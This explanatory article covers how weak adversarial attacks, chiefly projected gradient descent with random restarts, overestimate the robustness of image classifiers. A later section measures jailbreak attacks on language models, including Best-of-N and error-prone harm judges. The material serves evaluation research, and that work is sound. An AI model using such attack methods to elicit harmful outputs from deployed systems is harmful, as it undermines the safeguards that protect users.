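# How weak attacks overestimate adversarial robustness, and how far random restarts of projected gradient descent correct it

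## What an attack measures, and how projected gradient descent works

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. In image classifiers, the standard case, a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Researchers usually measure robustness by running an attack, which is a search for a harmful change within a fixed limit, and counting how often the attack fails. A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that input, but an attack can also fail because the search missed a harmful change that exists. Weak attacks therefore make classifiers look more robust than they are. If an attack misses more of these changes on one classifier than on another, the less robust classifier can even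 appear more robust.

The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), and researchers often strengthen it by running it several times from different random starting points. Determining how much of the bias these random restarts remove requires both mathematics and experiments, and both need some definitions first.

### Classifiers and allowed changes

To a classifier, an input x is a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784, each between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score s(x, k) for every class k and answers with the class that scores highest:

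f(x) = the class k with the largest s(x, k).

A gradient-based attack relies on the slope of the scores, which change smoothly almost everywhere, because the answer f(x) jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope.

An attack needs a limit, since anyone can fool a cat detector by swapping the cat for a dog. The usual limit is a ball around the original input:

B(x, ε) = all valid inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

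The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a measure of distance, most often l-infinity or l2. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an l-infinity ball allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once. The l2 distance is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attack can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Values of ε for the two distances are not directly comparable. For example, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.1 and an l2 distance of 2.8.

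The budget should be small enough that the true class stays the same throughout the ball. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give an l-infinity budget of 0.5 as an example that is too large. An attack with that budget can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

An adversarial example is an input inside B(x, ε) that the classifier gets wrong. Some authors require only that the classifier's answer differ from its answer on x. The two definitions agree whenever the classifier is correct on x. If it is already wrong on x, then x itself is an adversarial example under the first definition, while the second still requires moving far enough from x to change the answer.

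### Robust accuracy and adversarial severity

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right everywhere in the allowed region. For n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in B(xᵢ, ε).

At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, which takes one evaluation per test image. When ε is larger, the words "for every" cover a continuum of inputs in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Carlini and colleagues describe the exact value as usually intractable. Random sampling is a poor substitute. They calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

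Researchers instead report the share of test points at which their attack found no adversarial example. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define their measured robust accuracy this way. An attack can miss adversarial examples but cannot find ones that do not exist, so measured robust accuracy on a given test set is never below the true value.

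Robust accuracy depends on the choice of ε. Adversarial severity avoids that choice by asking how far away the nearest adversarial example lies. For a single input, write

ρ(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x).

(Strictly, this is an infimum, the limit that such distances approach.) Adversarial severity is the average of ρ(x) over the inputs. The name can mislead, because a larger severity means a more robust classifier.

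Both the term and the pointwise distance come from Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, but their average covers only the inputs that fail within a chosen ε, so it can fall when the classifier improves. Suppose ε is 4 and two inputs have nearest adversarial examples at distances 1 and 3, for an average of 2. If better training pushes the second distance out to 5, that input is no longer counted and the average falls to 1. Bastani and colleagues guarded against this by treating the frequency of failures as more important and using severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. Later papers, including *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2021), describe severity as the average over all inputs, and the word has that meaning from here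 on.

A weak attack also inflates the estimate of severity, because the search may find an adversarial example but miss a nearer one. The measured distance is then too large, even though the attack succeeded.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack algorithms, sorts gradient-based attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks search for the worst error within a given perturbation budget ε, and minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, but it can be used to estimate the smallest change by running it at several budgets, for instance with a binary search on ε for each input.

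### The steps of PGD

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat an attack as a search for the point in the allowed region where the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, is highest. Based on experiments with many random starts, they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find points with much higher loss than projected gradient descent (PGD) does.

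A run can start from the original input, but most evaluations now add random noise to it first. In the l-infinity case, they draw the noise for each coordinate uniformly between −ε and ε.

The attack then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and how steeply. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. A common alternative is the margin loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's score, which is positive exactly when the classifier misclassifies the input.

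PGD then takes a step to increase the loss. For l-infinity attacks, it discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its sign, so every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount α, the step size. To a first approximation, this raises the loss more than any other move that changes no coordinate by more than α. Mądry and colleagues also argue that signed steps make α easier to choose. For l2 attacks, PGD steps along the gradient divided by its length, so the size of the step does not depend on how steep the loss is.

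The step may land outside the allowed region, and projection brings it back to the nearest allowed point. In an l-infinity ball this means clipping each coordinate's change to the range from −ε to ε. In an l2 ball it means shrinking the whole change to length ε. Implementations for images also clip pixel values to between 0 and 1. One full iteration of the l-infinity attack is then

new x′ = Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′)) ),

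where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and Π the projection. (The procedure climbs the loss but carries the name "descent" because climbing a function is the same as descending its negative.) The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* fits the whole attack into about a dozen lines of code.

The loop ends after a set number of steps, or earlier if the implementation stops at the first wrong answer. Without early stopping, the result depends on which point the program returns. Cinà and colleagues point out that many implementations return the last point they visited, which may not be the best one.

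### A two-dimensional example

PGD may not find the highest loss in the allowed region. It climbs from its starting point and can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small allowed move lowers the loss, even when the loss is much higher elsewhere in the region.

Take an input with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B. Class A always scores 0. Class B scores whichever of these is larger:

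2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 or −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1.5.

The original input is (0, 0). B scores −1.5 there, so the classifier outputs A, which we assume is correct. The attack may change each coordinate by up to 1, so the allowed region is a square with opposite corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The loss is B's score minus A's, which here equals B's score. The step size is 0.5. The table shows two runs from different random starts.

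| | First run: position | B's score | Second run: position | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−0.3, 0.4) | −1.55 | (0.9, −0.2) | −1.6 |
| After step 1 | (−0.8, −0.1) | −1.05 | (1, 0.3) | −0.4 |
| After step 2 | (−1, −0.6) | −0.7 | (1, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| After step 3 | (−1, −1) | −0.5 | stopped: answer is B | |

At the first run's starting point, the second expression is larger and increases towards the lower left, so the run climbs that way. Its second step would reach −1.3, outside the square, so projection cuts it back to −1. The run ends in the corner, where B's score is still below zero, so the answer is still A. More steps would not help, because each would push against the corner and projection would undo it. The second run's starting point is, if anything, slightly worse, but the first expression is larger there, so the run climbs towards the upper right and finds an adversarial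 example after two steps.

A random start leads to the error whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.6, which holds on 24.5% of the square. Given enough steps, a single randomly started run therefore has a 24.5% chance of finding an adversarial example, which is the per-run success probability for this input. Adversarial examples fill only about 3% of the square, so following the gradient is far more likely to find one than picking a point at random. But a run that starts from the original input, with no random noise, always ends at the harmless corner.

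The example also shows how an attack can get severity wrong. The nearest adversarial examples lie just beyond (0.75, 0.75), at an l-infinity distance of 0.75. An attack with a larger budget that climbed only towards the lower left would first find an error just past (−1.5, −1.5), and would report a distance of 1.5, twice the true value.

### Restarts, settings and cost

A random restart is a further run of the same attack on the same input from a new random starting point. If any run finds an adversarial example, the input counts as broken. Measured robust accuracy is then the share of inputs that no run breaks, so extra restarts can lower it but cannot raise it. When the evaluation measures the distance to an adversarial example instead, the evaluator keeps the smallest distance found.

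Runs have to be combined input by input. Suppose one run fools a classifier on images 1 and 2 out of four, and another fools it on images 2 and 3. Each run alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, and so does their average, but the classifier withstood both runs only on image 4, so the correct figure is 25%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same method for combining different attacks. Software libraries automate it, and the SecML-Torch tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles* shows how to keep the example with the highest loss for each image.

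"PGD" therefore covers attacks of very different strengths, and a robustness figure means little without the attack's settings, mainly the number of steps, the step size, the loss and the number of restarts. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) fully specifies the attack used on a small classifier of clothing images: it takes 20 steps of 0.25ε each, uses cross-entropy loss, starts from uniformly random points, and keeps the worst case for each image over three restarts.

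The number of steps multiplied by the step size limits how far a run can travel. Durgule's runs can move each pixel by up to 5ε in total, more than enough to cross an allowed range that is 2ε wide. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A pixel can then travel 0.4, but the range is 0.6 wide, so a run that starts near one side cannot reach the other. They also tested with 100 steps. In the two-dimensional example, the second run would have failed with only one step, or with 20 steps of 0.01, despite its good starting point. Larger steps can also fail, because they can jump back and forth over a narrow peak. Croce and Hein note that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, the easy case in optimisation.

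The choice of loss can also affect whether restarts help. When a classifier assigns its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks almost to zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. Restarting in that area then does not help, because the attack has no direction to follow.

Carlini and colleagues suggest checking these settings by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. They also report that earlier work found it effective to use at least 10 random starting points.

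Each step takes one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient, so the number of gradients computed for one input is the number of steps times the number of runs. If Durgule's three restarts mean three runs in all, the attack computes 60 gradients per image. The heaviest MNIST setting that Mądry and colleagues list, 100 steps with 20 restarts, needs about 2,000 per image, or about 20 million for a test set of 10,000 images. Skipping images that an earlier run has already made the network misclassify reduces the total. Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes rather than iterations when they compare attacks, partly because the number of steps doesn't reflect the extra computation that restarts require. With a fixed amount of computation, more restarts mean fewer steps per run. Ten runs of 100 steps take as much computation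 as one run of 1,000.

### Searching in a latent space

Instead of changing pixels directly, an attack can change a compressed description of the image, which a second network, the generator, turns into an image. This description is a short list of numbers called the latent code, and the latent space is the set of all such codes. In the digit experiments of Buzhinsky and colleagues, a code has 64 numbers and an image has 784 pixels. After training, random codes (usually drawn from a normal distribution) should produce images that resemble the training data. An encoder finds a code for an existing image. The generator only approximately reproduces the image from that code, so an attack on a real photograph starts from a near copy of it.

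To search the latent space, PGD starts from a code z and looks for a change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that maximises the classifier's loss on the generated image G(z + δ). The loop is the same as the one described above, but each step takes more computation because the gradient has to pass back through the classifier and then the generator. Since ε limits the change to the code rather than to the pixels, a small latent perturbation can alter many pixels together, for instance by thickening the stroke of a digit, and the result may still look like an ordinary image. Buzhinsky and colleagues define latent versions of robust accuracy and adversarial severity, which measure distances between codes. The function that PGD maximises now combines two networks, so its local maxima need not resemble those of the classifier alone.

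## The mathematics of missed adversarial examples

When an attack misses an adversarial example, the miss can only make the classifier look more robust than it is, whether the attack searches pixels or latent codes. This assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input and that the evaluator can tell without error when an attack has succeeded.

### Why a failed search can only raise the result

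An input in a fixed test set is safe if the classifier labels every point in its allowed region correctly, and vulnerable otherwise. Every safe input survives any attack, as does any vulnerable input on which the search finds no error. Measured robust accuracy therefore equals true robust accuracy plus the fraction of test inputs that are vulnerable but survive the attack. This fraction is the overestimate, and it cannot be negative.

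Restarts can lower the measured robust accuracy towards the true value but never below it, and the remaining gap can be large. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, warn that the upper bound an attack gives on robust accuracy can be arbitrarily loose. For example, if an attack returned every image unchanged, the measured robust accuracy would equal the ordinary accuracy.

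An attack also gives an upper bound on severity if it succeeds on every input. When it finds an input at distance d that changes the classifier's answer, ρ(x) is at most d by definition, so the average of these distances is at least the true severity. Leaving out failures can make the average too low. In the earlier example with distances 1 and 5, the true severity is 3, but the average over successes is 1. Entering the search limit of 4 for the failure raises the average only to 2.5, so the bound still doesn't hold.

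### Bias is not sampling error

A test set is a sample, so measured accuracy also has sampling error. This error can make the accuracy too high or too low, and it shrinks with more images. For an accuracy of q measured on n independent images, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). At 50% accuracy, this is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000.

Testing on more images does not reduce the overestimate. An attack that misses a fifth of the vulnerable images among 1,000 will miss about a fifth among a million, so the larger test set only narrows the confidence interval around the overestimated robustness. For attacks on language models, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, similarly distinguish reliability (how much a result varies from sample to sample) from validity (whether it measures the intended quantity).

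It helps to write the bias as a formula. Let c be the accuracy on unchanged images and r the true robust accuracy. The difference c − r is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that have an adversarial example nearby. If the attack misses a fraction m of these, then

measured robust accuracy = r + m(c − r) = m·c + (1 − m)·r.

Measured robust accuracy is a weighted average of ordinary accuracy and true robust accuracy, with the miss rate m as the weight on ordinary accuracy. If a classifier has 90% ordinary accuracy and 50% true robust accuracy, an attack that misses a fifth of the vulnerable images gives a measured robust accuracy of 58%.

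A new training method can therefore improve its score by raising r or by raising m. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes attack-based scores as a tractable surrogate for the true risk, and warns that models may optimise the surrogate by making adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. Researchers who keep whichever classifier scores best will tend to select for large overestimates as well as robustness.

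### What restarts do for a single input

PGD is deterministic once its starting point is chosen. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) states that a run succeeds if and only if it starts in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, the set of points from which the search ends at that example. With uniformly random starts, the per-run success probability p is the fraction of the allowed region that these basins cover. In the two-dimensional example above, p was 24.5%.

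One run fails with probability 1 − p. If the starting points are independent, R runs all fail with probability

(1 − p)ᴿ,

where R counts every run, including the first. Lagaris and Tsoulos (2008), in *Stopping rules for box-constrained stochastic global optimization*, derive the same expression from the volumes of basins when a program searches for the minima of a function. The table shows how often a vulnerable input survives.

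| p | Survives 1 run | Survives 12 runs | Survives 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.02% | almost never | 5 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 7% | almost never | 14 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 28% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 89% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 90% | 2,995 |

If a single run finds the error with probability p, twelve independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^12. This is about 7% when p is 0.2, so twelve runs are nearly enough, but it rises to about 89% when p is 0.01. In the two-dimensional example, twelve runs would have a 3.4% chance of missing the error.

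The formula also gives an upper limit on p after a series of failures. Setting (1 − p)¹² = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.22, so if p were above 22%, twelve straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Twelve failures are thus good evidence against a large basin, but there could still be adversarial examples that one run in ten would find. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 straight failures.

For severity, the same calculation applies separately at each distance. Let p(t) be the chance that one run finds an adversarial example within distance t. The closest example found in R runs is farther than t with probability (1 − p(t))ᴿ. Suppose a run finds an example at distance 0.75 a quarter of the time and at 1.5 otherwise. The expected smallest distance is 1.31 after one run and 0.77 after twelve.

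These formulas assume that every run has the same settings and an independent start, but some attacks deliberately break these assumptions. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) draws each new start from a sphere whose radius is half the size of the best perturbation so far, so later runs depend on earlier ones. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) aims each restart at a different wrong class. This attack always succeeds in a toy problem where two restarts of ordinary PGD succeed 75% of the time. In a harder toy problem, two ordinary restarts succeed only 25% of the time. If two restarts mean two independent runs, these rates correspond to single-run success rates of p = 0.5 and p = 0.13.

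### Why hard inputs slow the decline

A test set contains inputs with many different values of p, and averaging them changes the picture. If p is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across the vulnerable inputs, the average miss rate after R runs is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴿ dp = 1/(R + 1),

or 1/13 (7.7%) after 12 runs. The average p is 0.5, but if every input had p = 0.5, twelve runs would miss only one in 4,096.

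The miss rate for each input falls exponentially with the number of runs, but the average miss rate falls much more slowly because each run mostly removes the easy inputs. In the uniform case, the first run breaks half of the vulnerable inputs. After twelve runs, the average p among the unbroken inputs is only 1/14, so a thirteenth run breaks about 7% of them.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when language models make many attempts at each maths problem, and in repeated attempts to make models answer harmful requests. They proved that how the average miss rate eventually falls depends on how many items have p near zero. If the density of p near zero is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹, the average miss rate eventually falls in proportion to R⁻ᵃ, and the converse holds under mild conditions. Doubling the number of runs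 then halves the misses when a = 1, but cuts them by only 24% when a = 0.4.

The beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b, gives an exact version. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a formula equivalent to the product of the R fractions b/(a + b), (b + 1)/(a + b + 1), and so on. Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform case. The last column of the table uses a = 0.4 and b = 4, the values from one of their simulations.

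| Runs | Every p = 0.5 | p uniform (average 0.5) | Every p = 0.09 | Beta with many hard inputs (average 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% missed | 50% missed | 91% missed | 91% missed |
| 12 | 0.02% | 7.7% | 32% | 56% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 1% | 0.007% | 26% |

The last two columns look the same after one run, but after 100 runs their miss rates are 0.007% and 26%. The result of a single run is therefore of little use for predicting what further restarts would achieve.

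For image classifiers, p is likely to be low for many inputs whose nearest adversarial example is close to the edge of the allowed region. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compares single runs of PGD on MNIST with the exact smallest adversarial distance for each image, and reports that PGD's success rate drops significantly as this distance approaches ε.

### How a weak attack reverses a ranking

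Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each get 100 unchanged images right. A has 50 vulnerable images and B has 60, so true robust accuracy is 50% for A and 40% for B. The vulnerable images of A are easy to break, with p = 0.9 each, and those of B are hard, with p = 0.1 each. The expected results are

A: 50 + 50 × 0.1ᴿ and B: 40 + 60 × 0.9ᴿ.

| Runs | A (true value 50%) | B (true value 40%) | Appears more robust |
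|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 94% | B |
| 12 | 50% | 57% | B |
| 18 | 50% | 49% | A |
| 30 | 50% | 43% | A |

A single run puts B 39 points ahead of A, although B is actually 10 points behind. Twelve runs remove almost all of the error for A but still overestimate B by 17 points, so B still ranks above A. Even with 18 runs, the number of surviving images varies enough by chance that B scores strictly below A in only about three evaluations out of five.

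The order is correct whenever the difference between the two overestimates is smaller than the true gap. If the overestimates are equal, both the order and the gap are correct, even if both scores are far too high. Equal miss rates do not guarantee either. In the weighted average above, if both classifiers have the same m < 1 and the same ordinary accuracy, the order is preserved but the gap is multiplied by 1 − m. If their ordinary accuracies differ, the order can reverse. For example, if A has 85% ordinary and 50% robust accuracy, and B has 95% and 45%, an attack that misses half of the vulnerable images on both gives 67.5% for A and 70% for B. The order reverses at any shared miss rate above one third.

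*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use standard attention, a component that weighs parts of the input against each other, with models that use a variant called differential attention. Running the attack from three random starts per input raised its success rate, but the differential attention models remained at least as vulnerable as the standard ones. More starts could still change this comparison.

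Mosbach and colleagues found that adding random restarts reversed the measured ranking of two MNIST classifiers. They tested both on 1,000 images using PGD with 200 steps. Both classifiers were trained on adversarial examples, and one also used adversarial logit pairing, which encourages similar scores for an image and its adversarial version. With one run, the classifier with logit pairing scored 93.8% and the other scored 92.7%. With 10,000 restarts and the same settings otherwise, they scored 85.7% and 88.0%. The restarts found adversarial examples for 81 more images on the classifier with logit pairing and 47 more on the other. The final gap is only 23 images, so a different sample of test images could narrow or reverse it, and the true values remain unknown.

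### When restarts do nothing

If p = 0, then (1 − p)ᴿ = 1 for every R. An adversarial example exists, but no starting point leads to it, for instance because the model's gradients are useless to the attack. If a fraction z of the vulnerable inputs have p = 0, the miss rate cannot fall below z, however many runs the evaluator does.

Economists have had the same problem when computing market equilibria, in which no firm wants to change its behaviour. *Inference From Random Restarts* (Nehzati and Cussen, 2026) recounts that Pakes and McGuire ran their algorithm from several starting points, always reached the same equilibrium and concluded that multiple equilibria did not seem to be a problem. Besanko and colleagues later found up to nine equilibria in a closely related model. They also proved that the Pakes–McGuire algorithm may systematically fail to compute some kinds of equilibria, a failure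 that no number of restarts would correct.

This makes a flat curve hard to interpret. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) increased the number of restarts from 1 to 10, and their classifier's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, fell only from 54.61% to 54.57%. They took this stability as a sign that gradients were not misleading the attack. The small change does show that few images had moderate values of p. But if a further 10% of all images were vulnerable with p = 0.001, going from one run to ten would lower the measured accuracy by only about 0.1 points, and if p were 0 for those images, the accuracy would not fall at all. They also ran a gradient-free attack, which is better evidence on this point because it can succeed where PGD's p is zero.

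Nehzati and Cussen also show how much the conclusion from repeated failure depends on prior assumptions. A smooth prior distribution for p gives zero probability to p being exactly 0, and no amount of data can change that. They therefore assign a separate probability to the case in which every start gives the same outcome, which for an attack means that no run can succeed. If that case and a vulnerable input with uniformly distributed p are equally likely at first, twelve failures raise the probability that no run can succeed to 13/14, or 93%. With the beta distribution from the table above, which has many hard inputs, the same failures raise it to only 64%. Neither figure is the probability that the input is safe, since an input can have adversarial examples that PGD never reaches.

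### Classifiers that answer at random

Some defences add random noise to each input before classifying it, so the same image can get different answers on different tries. The proof of one-sided error then no longer applies, because repeated tries can produce a wrong answer by chance alone. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that if each independent try classifies an image correctly with probability q, all N tries are correct with probability qᴺ. At q = 0.99, that is 89% for 12 tries and 37% for 100, even if the attacker does not change the image.

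Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the answers into votes. Accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, even with 100 copies per vote. It stayed flat in a version that reused the same noise every time.

Whether the fall in robust accuracy is a measurement error depends on the attacker. Someone who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one mistake benefits from chance mistakes. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a harmful perturbation exists would confuse them with successful searches. *ME-Net* (2019), which describes a random-masking defence, reports that more restarts can cut robust accuracy by a few percent. That loss may come from both better search and more opportunities for chance errors.

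Fixing the noise separates the two. Addepalli and colleagues used a fixed set of noise vectors when they ran several attacks on one image, and Lucas and colleagues reset the random seed before every prediction. But fixing the noise can also change what is measured. For DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, Lucas and colleagues measured 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three gave the same result as fresh noise. Fixed noise may weaken the defence, or fresh noise may have disrupted the attack and inflated the 88%. We can't tell which from the two scores alone.

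### When the judge of success makes mistakes

Checking an attack on an ordinary image classifier takes one evaluation, to see whether the predicted class is correct. The perturbation must also leave the true class unchanged, which is less certain when a generative model redraws the image. Attacks on language models need a judge to decide whether a response is harmful, and the judge is often another language model. If it labels a harmless response harmful, a failed attack counts as a success, and measured robustness can fall below its true value.

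Let a be the true success rate of an attack. If the judge flags a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of the failures, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate for single attempts as

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

They describe two systems with the same true rate, a = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The first system scores 0.46 and the second 0.60. This happens if the judge flags 76% of successes and 16% of failures on the first system, and 90% of successes and 30% of failures on the second. Equal overall accuracy therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

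Checking more responses makes at least one false alarm more likely, by the same formula that describes restarts. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 11% for 12 harmless responses and 63% for 100.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language-model judges, collected 6,642 human labels for responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. Only 1,437 of those labels, or 22%, rated the response harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but its counts agree with its remark that higher harm scores were rarer.) On a balanced set of responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. The study also adjusted attacks' success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful.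 In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, from the highest success rate to the lowest.

The correction is only approximate. People labelled only the responses that the automatic judge had flagged, so the number of harmful responses the judge missed is unknown. Multiplying by precision also assumes that each success rests on a single flagged response, but a success is more likely to be real when several responses to the same request are flagged. The study recommends collecting more than one flagged response per request.

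### How many restarts are enough?

The simplest way to set the number of starts is to choose the smallest basin worth finding. Törn, in *Global Optimization*, assumes a minimum basin share p and picks the number of starts k so that 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability that at least one start lands in a basin of that size, is high enough. This gives the last column of the first table, with 14 runs for p = 0.2 and 299 for p = 0.01. The calculation is exact, but the evaluator has to supply p.

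Other researchers have tried to use the results of the search to decide when to stop. Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, treat the optima found so far as a sample and compute a probability distribution for the total number of optima. The optimisation library Pyomo has a rule that estimates how much remains undiscovered and stops the search when the estimate is small enough.

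Such rules can stop far too early. Lagaris and Tsoulos tested one that estimates the total number of optima as w(t − 1)/(t − w − 2) after t searches have found w different ones, and stops once the estimate is at most w + 0.5. If every search ends at the same point, the rule stops after seven searches, when the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of starts leading elsewhere is still 35%. On a test function with four dimensions (an image has hundreds or thousands) and 100 minima, it stopped after finding 12 minima on average. The most thorough rule found 95, but needed about 1,100 times as many function evaluations.

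Pooling information across inputs is more promising than asking whether each input needs more runs. Feng and colleagues counted the successes on each item and fitted a distribution of p to the whole set. From 100 tries per harmful request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fitting the distribution of p estimated the exponent as accurately as fitting a line to the success curve, with roughly 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

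To use this method on PGD, an evaluator would have to record how many runs succeed on each image, rather than stopping at the first success. The statistical model would also need an extra term, because a beta distribution assumes that enough attempts would break every item, while a test set contains safe images with p = 0. Safe images, vulnerable images that PGD can never break and images with extremely small p all produce the same record of failures. Distinguishing them requires a different attack or a verifier, a program that can prove no adversarial example exists.

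## Experiments that vary the number of restarts

How much restarts help depends on how per-run success probabilities are spread across the test images, and an evaluator cannot know this beforehand. Researchers have therefore run PGD many times on the same images to find out. On some classifiers the extra runs changed almost nothing, and on others they destroyed nearly all of the apparent robustness. (In these papers "restarts" usually counts every run, so one restart means a single run.)

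### A hundred thousand starts per image

Mądry and colleagues report the most reassuring results. They started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, and ran each attack until the loss stopped rising. They tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, which learned from adversarial examples generated during training. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers.

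The runs reached different points. The l2 distances between their endpoints were close to those expected for random points in the ball, and the perturbations were almost at right angles. On the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The allowed region therefore seemed to contain many separate peaks of similar height.

This led to the conjecture mentioned earlier, that an attack using only gradients will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. Mądry and colleagues allowed that the region might contain isolated maxima with much higher loss, but argued that gradient-based methods would struggle to find them. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power.

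Restarts can matter even when runs end with similar losses. If the loss needed for a wrong answer lies within the narrow range of final losses, some runs will succeed and others will fail. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that using 20 runs instead of one on an adversarially trained MNIST network lowered measured robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps per run, a drop of 280 images in a test set of 10,000. With 100 steps per run, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3%.

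### When most starts fail

A family of defences from 2018 produced much larger drops. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training methods that act on the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Besides adversarial logit pairing, described earlier, they proposed two methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of unchanged images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

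Mosbach and colleagues trained a network with logit squeezing on MNIST and attacked it with ε = 0.3. The default attack took 40 steps of 0.01, too few to cross the whole allowed range, and gave a robust accuracy of 70.6%. Using 200 steps of about 0.2 lowered this to 39.0%, and adding 10,000 restarts lowered it to 5.0%. The default attack had therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at least 65.6 percentage points. Better step settings accounted for 31.6 of these points and restarts for the other 34. With clean logit pairing, robust accuracy fell similarly, from 62.4% to 29.1% and then to 4.1%. Mosbach and colleagues report results only for one run and for 10,000, so we can't tell how much 12 runs would have lowered robust accuracy.

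They also tried SPSA, which estimates gradients by comparing the loss at nearby points instead of computing them directly. One run left the logit-squeezing network at 54.1% accuracy, so SPSA was stronger than the default PGD attack but much weaker than PGD with good step settings. A gradient-free attack can expose misleading gradients, but its failure is weak evidence of robustness if the attack searches poorly.

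To see why PGD needed so many starts, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image along two random directions in the input space. For networks trained with the logit methods, these plots could contain many separate peaks. Many PGD runs can therefore end at a peak where the loss is too low for the network to misclassify the image.

Each of their histograms shows the final losses of 10,000 runs on one image, for the network with clean logit pairing. A line marks a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Above it, the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine classes must be more probable and the classifier is wrong. On some images, only runs with a good starting point passed the line.

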